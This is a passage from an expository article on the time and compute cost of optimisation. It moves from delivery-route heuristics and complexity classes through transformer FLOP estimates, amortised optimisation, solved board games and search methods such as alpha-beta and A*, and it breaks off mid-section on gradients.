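# The Cost of Optimisation in Time and Compute

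## What optimisation is and how its cost is counted

Optimisation means finding an option that scores well on a stated objective. The objective assigns a number to every option, such as the length of a route, the cost of a factory schedule, or the error of a statistical model on its data. Logistics, engineering, finance and machine learning all depend on optimisation, which usually takes far more time and compute per decision than applying a rule someone has already learned. A chess program that examines millions of positions before moving must repeat that work on every move, while a player who has memorised the opening needs almost no calculation until the game leaves the part she memorised. Much of machine learning moves this computation from the moment of decision to an earlier training phase.

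A *candidate* is an option under consideration. *Search* is optimisation that generates and evaluates many candidates before returning one. A *heuristic* is a rule that usually gives a good answer with little time or compute, without comparing many candidates.

### A delivery route

In the travelling salesman problem, a van driver must find the shortest route that leaves a depot, visits every stop once and returns. A candidate is one round trip through all the stops, and the objective is its total distance. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, describe how researchers have tested new optimisation methods on this problem for decades.

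A delivery route with ten stops, including the depot where it starts and ends, can visit the other nine in 9! = 362,880 orders. A route driven backwards has the same length, which leaves 181,440 distinct round trips. Exhaustive search measures all of them and keeps the shortest. The best-known heuristic is to always drive to the nearest unvisited stop. The driver looks at nine distances at the depot, eight at the next stop, and so on down to one, which makes 45 distance comparisons. With twenty stops, there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> round trips and 190 comparisons. A computer that measured a billion round trips a second would complete the exhaustive search in a fifth of a millisecond for ten stops and nearly two years for twenty.

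Nobody solves a problem with twenty stops by checking every route. *Graph Neural Network Guided Local Search for the Traveling Salesperson Problem* (2021) reports that Concorde, a specialised program that finds the shortest route exactly, took about 0.12 seconds to solve one, while the nearest-stop rule took less than a millisecond. The number of candidate routes, 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, therefore doesn't measure how much computation the best known search method needs.

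This saving makes the route longer, because a driver who follows the rule ignores how a short hop now affects the distances left to drive. According to a teaching page from the University of Magdeburg, the extra distance comes from a few severe mistakes, in which the van skips some stops early on and has to travel long distances to reach them at the end. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, found that the rule's routes were on average 17% longer than the shortest on random maps with twenty stops, and 25% longer with a hundred. The gap then levels off. Johnson and McGeoch measured it at 23% for a million stops, relative to a lower bound very close to the true optimum.

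Those are averages, and single maps vary a good deal (the standard deviation at twenty stops is about ten percentage points). If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, the rule's route for twenty stops is guaranteed to be at most three times as long as the shortest. Without that condition, the guarantee no longer holds. Gutin (2001) proved in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* that the nearest-stop rule returns the worst possible route for some sets of distances. Shortest distances by road satisfy the condition, so the delivery company can use the rule if a fifth more driving costs less than a better plan.

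### How fast the work grows

The *state space* is the set of all situations a problem can be in. For the van, a situation is its current position and the stops it has already visited. Ten stops give 2,305 situations, far fewer than the number of round trips, because different partial routes can lead to the same situation. For example, a van at C that has already visited A and B has the same task left whichever of the two it visited first.

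| Quantity | 10 stops | 20 stops | 40 stops | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs to add up for one given route | 10 | 20 | 40 | linear |
| Comparisons under the nearest-stop rule | 45 | 190 | 780 | polynomial |
| Situations in the state space | 2,305 | about 5 million | about 10<sup>13</sup> | exponential |
| Distinct round trips | 181,440 | about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | about 10<sup>46</sup> | faster than exponential |

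Under linear growth, doubling the size of the problem doubles the work. Under polynomial growth, the work grows as a fixed power of the size. The nearest-stop rule takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n stops, which grows roughly as the square of n, so doubling the stops roughly quadruples the work. Under exponential growth, the work is multiplied by about the same factor each time the problem gets one unit bigger. The number of situations grows this way, slightly more than doubling with every added stop. The number of round trips grows even faster because the multiplier keeps rising. The eleventh stop multiplies the number of trips by ten, and the twenty-first multiplies it by twenty.

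These labels describe large problems and can mislead about small ones. The exponential 2<sup>n</sup> is smaller than the polynomial n<sup>10</sup> for every n from 2 to 58. The labels also tend to describe the worst case. Johnson and McGeoch note that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, any exact method for the route problem must take time that grows faster than every polynomial on its hardest instances. Yet when they wrote, programs routinely solved hundred-stop problems within minutes.

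### Operations, elapsed time and memory

"Cost" can mean the number of operations, the elapsed time, or the memory a computation uses. In numerical work, operations are usually counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Operation counts are convenient because they depend on the method and not on the machine that runs it.

Elapsed time also depends on the machine. A thousand processors can measure a thousand round trips at once, which reduces the elapsed time but not the number of operations. They help less with the nearest-stop rule, because each search for the nearest stop starts from the stop chosen before it. The *serial depth* of a computation is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

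Even on one chip, the number of operations predicts running time well in some cases and poorly in others. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a design change applied to two small language models. In the first, the change added about 0.6% to the operations per token, but the median time to process a single input rose by 20%, from 117 to 141 milliseconds. In the second, it added about 0.3% to the operations, but the time fell by 12%. These timings are descriptive, so neither figure should be given much weight alone, but counting only operations would have missed both changes. Operations were a much better guide to time in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), where the new training method runs a second pass through the model during the last quarter of training. The full run used 1.25 times as many operations as ordinary training and, based on measured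 step times, took 1.27 times as long, probably because the second pass mostly repeats the same kind of work as the first.

Memory limits are often why running time does not grow in proportion to the number of operations. Johnson and McGeoch calculated that a table of distances between 10,000 arbitrary points would fill roughly 200 megabytes, a great deal in the 1990s, so they had the computer recalculate each distance whenever it was needed. This saved memory but required more operations. They also found that running times on large maps grew faster than the operation counts, because the data no longer fitted in the processor's small, fast memory and had to come from slower storage.

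An algorithm can also use more memory to save time. An exact route-finder can store the shortest way of reaching each situation in the state space and build longer partial routes from the stored ones. For twenty stops, it extends partial routes about 45 million times instead of checking 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> complete round trips, but it must keep a table with millions of entries.

### Training and inference

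A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training is an optimisation that sets these numbers. The candidates are settings of the parameters, and the objective is usually the model's error on its training data. The computer calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. *Inference* is running the trained model on a new input without changing its parameters.

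Most current language models are *transformers*, a neural-network design that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A *dense* transformer uses all its parameters on every token. For a dense transformer with N parameters, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave two approximations that researchers still use:

- inference costs about 2N operations per token processed;
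- training costs about 6N operations per training token.

*CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains where the numbers come from. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass to find how the error depends on every parameter. This takes about twice as much computation, or 4N, because it computes the effect of each layer's inputs as well as its weights. The total is 6N.

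Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A query of a thousand tokens, counting both prompt and answer, takes about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, so three billion such queries would take as many operations as training.

Both approximations leave out part of the work of *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in its context. The fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues is

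$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{context length} \times \text{width},$$

where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. In a standard transformer the second term is a fraction (context length)/(12 × width) of the first. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600 that comes to 5%, and Kaplan and colleagues reasonably dropped it. Contexts have since grown. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), this part of attention takes 10–15% of operations on short sequences and 69% at 64,000 tokens. A count that ignored it there would come out more than three times too low.

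In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts, N has to mean the number of *active* parameters, the ones a token passes through. Mixtral-8×7B, for instance, uses two experts out of eight for each token (*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2025). *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) uses active parameters in the 6N rule for training, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses them in the 2N rule for inference.

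The amount of data read from memory does not shrink in proportion. The second of those papers gives a formula for how many experts the chip must read from memory when it processes several tokens together. If each token uses a quarter of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of sixteen tokens will use about 99% of them.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two ways of reaching an optimised answer. *Direct optimisation* solves each new problem by optimising when it arises. *Amortised optimisation* trains a function once, on many problems, so that each new answer takes only one evaluation of that function.

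His two formulas become simpler in terms of the van. Let x be the map of stops, y a round trip, and f(y; x) the length of that trip on that map. Direct optimisation computes

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(y; x),$$

the y that makes the length smallest, afresh for each map. Amortised optimisation instead looks for good parameters φ of a function g:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(y^*(x),\, g_\phi(x)\big)\big].$$

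Here L measures how far the function's answer is from the right one, and the symbol E takes the average over the training maps. Once training is over, the answer for a new map is simply g<sub>φ*</sub>(x), with no comparison of round trips left to do. (Millidge wrote a maximum in both places, but his quantities are a divergence and a loss, which one wants small, so a minimum must be what he meant.)

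The term "amortised" predates the distinction. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces it to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, where it meant spreading the computation used for optimisation over many problems. Total computation falls only after enough problems have been solved to offset the training. The saving per problem can be large. In one example from Amos, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, excluding training time, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

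Kool and colleagues did this for delivery routes. They trained a network for about nine hours on randomly generated twenty-stop maps. The network then built routes one stop at a time, as the nearest-stop rule does, but its routes were only 0.34% longer than the shortest, against 17% for the rule. The running time for 10,000 test maps rounds to zero seconds. The network learned from the lengths of its own routes, without solved examples, so Millidge's formula is a little too narrow if taken literally, though he acknowledged that training by reward has to manage without known solutions. Amos's definition covers training both with and without solved examples, since it allows the training loss to use the objective f itself.

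The network has still only learned a heuristic, which may fail on maps unlike the ones it trained on. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, tested learned route-finders on unfamiliar instances of the same problem, without retraining, and many did worse than always driving to the nearest stop next. A direct optimiser doesn't depend on training, so it is limited instead by the computation available when the problem arrives.

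Millidge's distinction has drawn some fair objections. In the discussion under *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a summary and commentary on his idea, one reader pointed out that a language model that chooses its most probable next token is also taking a maximum. That is true, but it takes the maximum over scores that the learned function has already produced. Kool's network likewise chooses the highest-scoring next stop without ever measuring the length of an alternative route. A harder objection from the same discussion is that a function trained on enough data might learn to carry out a search internally. The training method alone would then not be enough to tell which kind of optimiser it is.

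The summary treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, and most capable systems fall between them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, searches ahead through possible moves, but it uses trained networks to choose which moves to examine and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Amos uses the term *semi-amortised* for models that use the objective while they run, typically to improve an answer over several steps. Kool and colleagues combined the two kinds in a simple way. They drew 1,280 routes per map from the trained network, measured them all and kept the shortest. This cut the excess length from 0.34% to 0.08% but required generating 1,280 times as many routes.

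## How search cost grows with the size of the problem

Search is *super-linear* if the work grows faster than the size of the problem. Descriptions of search often use the term, but whether it applies depends on what counts as the size. Exhaustive search checks every candidate, so the time it takes is linear in the number of candidates. The delivery company, however, starts with ten addresses, which give 181,440 possible round trips. As the number of stops increases, the time needed to check every trip grows faster than exponentially.

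Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, measures a problem's size by the length of its description. A short description can imply an enormous number of candidate solutions, most simply when each candidate is a sequence of choices.

### Trees of choices

A planner who must make several choices in a row can draw the possibilities as a tree. The *branching factor* b is the average number of choices at each step, and the depth d is the number of steps. The first step gives b branches, each of which splits into b more, so after d steps the tree has b<sup>d</sup> leaves, one for every possible sequence.

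Chess players have about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A search four moves ahead, two by each player, covers 35<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.5 million sequences. A search eight moves ahead covers 35<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>. A computer that examined a billion sequences a second would finish the shorter search in 1.5 milliseconds and the longer one in about 38 minutes. Faster hardware adds little depth, because a computer a thousand times faster could look less than two moves further ahead in the same time.

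The tree has a separate branch for each sequence of choices, even though many sequences can lead to the same situation, as partial routes did for the van. In the board game Othello, a player has about ten moves to choose from and a game lasts about 58 moves. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) therefore puts the number of possible games at around 10<sup>58</sup>. It puts the number of possible board positions at only around 10<sup>28</sup>. A program that recognises positions it has already examined has far less to search, although 10<sup>28</sup> positions are still far too many to check one by one.

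### Grids and the curse of dimensionality

In other problems, the solution is a set of numbers instead of a sequence of moves. A chemist who wants the best temperature, pressure and acidity for a reaction could try every combination of ten values of each, which takes 10<sup>3</sup> = 1,000 experiments. Ten quantities would take ten billion experiments. In general, a grid with k values in each of n dimensions has k<sup>n</sup> points. Halving the grid spacing doubles k, which multiplies the number of points by 2<sup>n</sup>, or 1,024 for ten dimensions.

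Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. (The exact route-finder, which stores partial routes in a table, uses dynamic programming.) Bellman was studying how to control a system over time, and researchers now usually describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for taking each action in each state, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. A solution is a *policy*, which gives an action for every state.

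Bellman's method for finding the best policy, *value iteration*, starts with a guess V at the total future cost from every state and repeatedly improves it:

$$V_{\text{new}}(i) = \min_k \Big[ c_i^k + \gamma \sum_j p_{ij}^k \, V_{\text{old}}(j) \Big]$$

Here c is the immediate cost of action k in state i, p is the probability that this action leads to state j, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. One sweep updates every state. With N states and M actions, the computer adds up N terms for each of the MN combinations of state and action. A sweep therefore takes on the order of MN<sup>2</sup> steps (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, which first appeared in 1995).

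Suppose a factory has thirty machines, each either working or broken. The factory then has 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>9</sup>, possible states. With ten actions, a full sweep over every action and every pair of current and next states takes about 10<sup>19</sup> steps, which would take about 365 years at a billion steps a second.

That figure assumes that any state can follow any other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that sweeps are faster when most transitions are impossible. If each action could lead to only five states, a sweep would take the computer about 54 seconds. Each extra machine would still double the time, so with ten more machines a sweep would take 15 hours.

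Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so reducing that error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 688 when γ is 0.99. Littman and colleagues constructed a process with only three states in which the number of sweeps needed to find the right action grows faster than 1/(1 − γ).

Here too, whether such problems count as easy depends on how size is measured. Littman and colleagues explain that when the description lists every state separately, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the data. A description of the factory in terms of thirty variables is much shorter than a list of a billion states, so an efficient method would have to run in time polynomial in the *logarithm* of the number of states, which they call considerably harder.

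### A lower bound for every algorithm

A better method might need less time and compute than the ones described so far. For some problems, however, mathematicians have proved that every method must use a large amount.

In *black-box* optimisation, an algorithm can learn about the objective only by choosing a point and asking for its value, as when every evaluation is a laboratory experiment. Suppose there are n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and that the objective is *Lipschitz* with constant L. This means that if no input changes by more than r, the value changes by at most L × r. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin founded the theory of how many evaluations such problems require in the 1970s. In a lecture based on this theory, Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that an algorithm that guarantees an answer within ε of the minimum needs

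$$N(\varepsilon) \geq \left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^n$$

evaluations. For n = 10, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 100<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup>. A computer that made a billion evaluations a second would need more than 3,000 years.

The proof uses an imaginary adversary who chooses the function while the algorithm is running. The adversary divides the space of inputs into 10<sup>20</sup> small cubes with sides of 0.01, and returns zero for every point the algorithm evaluates. If the algorithm stops after fewer than 10<sup>20</sup> evaluations, there is at least one cube in which it has not evaluated any point. The adversary then chooses a function that is zero everywhere except in that cube, where it slopes down to a minimum at the centre. The centre is 0.005 from the nearest wall and the steepest slope allowed is 2, so the minimum is −0.01.

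This function agrees with every answer the adversary gave, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The algorithm returns a point where the value is zero, so it misses the minimum by 0.01. To guarantee a smaller error, the algorithm has to test every cube. (If it returns a point it never evaluated, the adversary needs a second untested cube, which changes the number of cubes the algorithm has to test by one.)

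Using earlier answers to choose the next point doesn't help, because here the answers are all the same and give no information about where the dip is. Gradients wouldn't help either, since the function is flat and its gradient is zero wherever the algorithm looks.

Randomness only slightly weakens the result. The proof in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) runs an arbitrary, possibly randomised, algorithm on a constant function and then changes the function in a cube that the algorithm is likely to miss. Such a cube exists if the algorithm makes fewer than half as many evaluations as there are cubes, because at least one cube then has less than an even chance of containing an evaluation.

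Nesterov concludes that a uniform grid, the crudest method available, is optimal in the worst case. Evaluating the centre of each of the 10<sup>20</sup> cubes always finds a value within 0.01 of the minimum, because no point is more than 0.005 from a centre. According to *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020), the error of a grid search with N evaluations in n dimensions is of order N<sup>−1/n</sup>. With ten inputs, halving the error therefore takes 1,024 times as many evaluations.

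All this assumes that the algorithm is given L. An algorithm given only the desired accuracy cannot stop with a guarantee that its answer is that accurate, because a steeper and narrower dip could always lie between the points it has tested.

The bound describes the worst case over all Lipschitz functions. A function that is flat except in one cube out of 10<sup>20</sup> is unlike most objectives that engineers meet, and an algorithm may need far fewer evaluations if it can rely on more than the Lipschitz condition. For example, if the objective were known to be convex, it would have a single valley, and the adversary could not hide a separate dip elsewhere.

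### Problems that are hard even with a full description

The adversary argument works because the algorithm can learn about the function only by testing points. An algorithm given the complete formula could in principle find the minimum without testing any, so the argument does not apply to it. When the formula is given, complexity theorists instead compare the problem's difficulty with that of other problems.

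The class *NP* contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Nesterov uses the example of dividing n stones with whole-number weights into two piles of equal weight. Checking a proposed division takes a few additions, but finding one is NP-hard. Each stone can go in either pile, so thirty stones give 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, divisions to try.

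Another method, however, takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the total weight of the stones. If none of the thirty stones weighs more than 100 units, the total is at most 3,000 and the problem is easy. This does not contradict NP-hardness, because the total weight can be exponential in the length of the problem's description. A weight of 10<sup>30</sup> takes only 31 digits to write down, but the second method would then need roughly 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which is impractical. The stones are therefore hard to divide only when there are many of them and their weights have many digits.

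Nesterov then turns the stones into a problem about minimising a smooth function. If the weights are a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub>, the function is

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i^4 - \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)^4 + (1 - x_1)^4.$$

The first two terms together are never negative, and they are zero only if all the x<sub>i</sub> have the same square. The last term is zero only if x<sub>1</sub> = 1. If both conditions hold, every x<sub>i</sub> is 1 or −1, which assigns each stone to one of two piles. The remaining term is zero only if the two piles weigh the same. So the minimum of f is zero exactly when the stones can be divided equally, and an algorithm that minimised every degree-four polynomial in polynomial time could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

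This function is smooth and its formula fits on one line. Therefore, even with a full description of the objective, optimisation can take more than polynomial time in the worst case (unless P = NP).

### Hidden information and several agents

In a Markov decision process, the controller can always observe the current state. A robot's sensors usually show only part of its surroundings, so its decision problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP.

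Suppose that at each of ten steps a robot receives one of two sensor readings and then takes one of two actions. A single reading rarely reveals the state, so the best action can depend on all the readings so far. There are 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>10</sup> = 2,046 possible histories of readings. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so there are 2<sup>2,046</sup>, or about 10<sup>616</sup>, policies.

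A planner can find the best plan without comparing every possible plan by working through the tree of readings and actions, which has 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, leaves. At each point it calculates how likely every state is, given the history of actions and readings so far. This set of probabilities, the *belief state*, is enough to choose the best action for that history without considering the others. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the planner needs little memory because it can examine one branch at a time.

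The class *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning a limited number of steps in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in this class and as hard as any problem in it. Researchers expect that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but this remains unproven.

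With two robots, the planner can no longer choose actions one history at a time. Each robot's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on sensor readings that only the other robot has. The planner must therefore choose two complete policies that work well together, and in the example above there are about 10<sup>1,232</sup> possible pairs.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) proves that this problem is complete for *NEXP*, the class of yes/no problems with proposed solutions that can be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP are known to lie outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the decentralised problem. Unlike the claims about NP and PSPACE, this doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

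| Who controls the process | Complete for | Time for an exact solution in the worst case | Is a polynomial-time method ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P | polynomial | no, one exists |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE | exponential with known methods | not proven |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP | probably doubly exponential | yes |

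The table applies to plans with fewer steps than there are states, and it gives time relative to the size of a description that lists every state. Doubly exponential growth means growth like 2 raised to the power 2<sup>n</sup>.

The proof for several agents shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start with the puzzle of covering a large square grid with tiles when only certain tiles may be neighbours, and turn it into a game for two agents. The game picks two squares at random. Each agent learns the position of one of them and must name a tile for it. The agents lose if their tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are adjacent and the tiles don't match.

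To be sure of never losing, both agents must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid. If the grid has 2<sup>20</sup> squares along each side, revealing the two positions one binary digit at a time takes only 80 steps, but the tiling must cover about 10<sup>12</sup> squares. The size of the plan can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps in the game.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra computation to the agents' lack of a common belief state, and points out that a channel that made every observation public would turn the decentralised problem back into one with a single controller. Two robots that can exchange all their readings freely and without delay are thus much easier to plan for. Often they can't, and Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots that lose time for pushing a box whenever they stop to communicate.

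Planning with hidden information becomes harder still when there is no limit on the number of steps. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a policy with the required performance exists, even with unlimited time. The proof also rules out approximating the best policy unless later rewards count for less. If they do, a planner can approximate it by ignoring the distant future, where little reward remains.

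### Worst cases and two solved games

All these results describe the worst case. They show that some instances of a problem take a lot of computation to solve, or would if the usual conjectures hold, but not how common those instances are. Littman and colleagues found the complexity results of their time of little use to practitioners. They cite experiments on Markov decision processes in which easy problems were mixed with extraordinarily hard ones.

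A bad worst case can also come from the method rather than the problem. Policy iteration, another way of solving Markov decision processes, starts with some policy and repeatedly improves it. A version that changes the action in only one state at a time can pass through 2<sup>N/2 − 2</sup> policies on a specially constructed problem with N states, or about 268 million when N = 60. The usual version improves all the states at once and takes only polynomial time for a fixed γ.

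Board games let researchers measure how the work needed to find an optimal strategy compares with the size of the state space. Researchers call a game *weakly solved* when they know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a strategy that achieves it, and *strongly solved* when they know the result from every possible position.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*, finding that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. One program worked backwards from finished games until it had the result of all 3.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> positions with ten pieces or fewer. Others searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in this database. Players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and the two searches meet early. The forward search took roughly 10<sup>14</sup>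 computations.

Neither a database nor a forward search would have been practical alone. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a database of the whole game would fill 10<sup>18</sup> bytes even with excellent compression. A forward search without a database would have had to examine about 10<sup>21</sup> positions, under assumptions they call unreasonably optimistic.

The project ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of several years because the remaining work was too much for the computers of the time. At its peak it used more than 200 processors. The database for up to eight pieces originally took seven years to compute. In 2001 the team could recompute it in a month, about 84 times faster. But allowing ten pieces instead of eight multiplies the number of positions by 88, so the speedup was enough for about two more pieces.

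Sixteen years after the checkers proof, Takizawa announced a weak solution of Othello, which is also a draw. He began with all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same, and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the result of each. He then selected 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove the draw. Confirming these estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched an average of about a billion further positions for each. All 2,587 estimates were correct.

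| Game | Possible positions | Positions searched or stored | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | one in 4 million |
| Othello | about 10<sup>28</sup> | about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | one in 7 billion |

The shares are rough, since the number of Othello positions is an estimate and a search can count the same position more than once. Still, Othello has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers, and solving it took only about 11,000 times as much searching. Both projects used pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result, and both left most positions unsolved. If an opponent blunders, Takizawa's program will not lose, but it may miss the win.

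Takizawa reports a speed of 12 million positions a second for each gigahertz of a processor core. At that speed, a single 3-gigahertz core would still have needed about 1,300 years to do the work. Much of the work went on positions in which one player was already far ahead according to Edax's estimate. A proof cannot skip them, because the estimate might be wrong.

Chess has between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> positions, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, who expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. Takizawa thinks that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without solving the game, because they don't need to prove that a move is perfect before playing it. Russell and Subramanian remark in *Provably Bounded-Optimal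 Agents* that a program designed to always find the right move might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

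## What makes some searches cheap

An algorithm can skip some candidates and still find the best one only if the results for the others give information about those it skips. Every efficient search method relies on some regularity of this kind and saves little without it.

### Reusing partial results

The exact route-finder that stores partial routes is the *Held–Karp algorithm*, which Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp proposed in 1962. Let D(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that leaves the depot, visits every stop in the set S and ends at stop j. The van must reach j from some other stop i in S, so

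$$D(S, j) = \min_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} \big[ D(S \setminus \{j\},\, i) + d(i, j) \big],$$

where d(i, j) is the distance between two stops. The computer fills in D for sets of one stop, then two, and so on, and finally adds the drive home. For n stops this takes at most roughly n<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>n</sup> steps, or about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> for twenty. (The exact number of extensions, (n − 1)(n − 2)2<sup>n−3</sup>, comes to the 45 million mentioned earlier.)

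The work still grows exponentially with the number of stops. Forty stops need about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> extensions, which a computer making a billion a second could finish in two or three days, but the full table would have about 10<sup>13</sup> entries.

The algorithm works only if the order of the earlier stops doesn't affect the rest of the route. If a toll depended on which roads the van had already used, the shorter of two partial routes might no longer be the better one, and the table would need more entries.

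### Skipping moves and estimating distances

A chess program looks for the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best replies. Suppose it has found that move A leads to an equal position, and the first reply it examines to move B wins a rook for the opponent. It can skip the other 34 replies to B, because B is already worse than A. *Alpha-beta pruning* skips such replies throughout the search tree and still returns as good a move as a full search.

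At best, alpha-beta search examines about 2b<sup>d/2</sup> leaves instead of b<sup>d</sup>, where b is the number of moves per position and d is the search depth. To prove that a player can get at least a certain result, the program needs only one good move for that player at each turn, together with every reply. The tree then branches only at every other step and has b<sup>d/2</sup> leaves. A similar tree with the roles reversed proves that the player can't get more. With 35 moves per position and a depth of eight, the search examines about 3 million leaves instead of 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>. At a billion leaves a second, it takes 3 milliseconds instead of 38 minutes.

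The program achieves this only if it always examines the strongest move first. It prunes nothing if the moves are in the worst order. Chess programs therefore sort the moves by a quick estimate before searching them, and some use a trained network for this.

An estimate can also guide a search for the shortest path to a goal. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published an algorithm that does this, *A\** (pronounced "A star"), in 1968. It adds the length of each partial path to an estimate of the distance remaining, and always extends the path with the smallest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path that the algorithm selects is a shortest one, since every other path already has a total at least as large. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the goal is never too high.

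On an open square grid with the goal 100 squares due east, a search without an estimate of the remaining distance examines nearly 20,000 squares before reaching it. A\* with the exact grid distance examines about 100, all on the direct line. Obstacles make the estimate less accurate and the search longer. If the estimate is too low by a fixed percentage, the work can still grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

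### Sampling the future

Value iteration had to update all 2<sup>30</sup> states of the factory with thirty machines. In 2002 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published *sparse sampling*, which plans only for the factory's current state. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the recursion. For each action, the planner simulates C possible next states. It repeats this from each of those states, down to a depth of H steps, then works back up the tree, averaging over the samples and taking the best action at each state.

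With ten actions and ten samples per action, a tree H steps deep has 100<sup>H</sup> leaves, or a million for three steps and ten billion for five. Ten more machines would multiply the number of states by 1,024, but the number of leaves would stay the same. This is because the accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples and the spread of the values, not on the number of states, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country.

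The number of steps ahead now determines the amount of computation. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) notes that the bounds of Kearns and colleagues are exponential in the effective horizon, and that no planner with only a black-box simulator can avoid this in the worst case. The effective horizon is the number of steps before discounting makes later rewards negligible. If γ is 0.9, a reward 22 steps away still counts for about a tenth of its value, but a tree that deep would have 100<sup>22</sup> leaves, which is too many to compute. The planner that *Graph Sparse Sampling* proposes also reuses partial results, by letting different branches share sampled states instead of growing separate subtrees.

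### What a gradient is worth

When the candidates are lists of n numbers and the objective is smooth, the slope at one point can be used to estimate the values nearby. The *gradient* is the list of partial derivatives, one for each number. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so *gradient descent* repeatedly steps in the opposite direction.

An algorithm that can only evaluate the objective could estimate the gradient by changing one variable at a time, which takes n + 1 evaluations for n variables. It could also try random directions. About half of them lead downhill however large n is, but the drop is usually tiny.

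To see how tiny, let g be the gradient, and suppose that the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance. For a step of length t in the direction u,

$$f(x + tu) - f(x) \leq t\,(g \cdot u) + \tfrac{K}{2}t^2.$$

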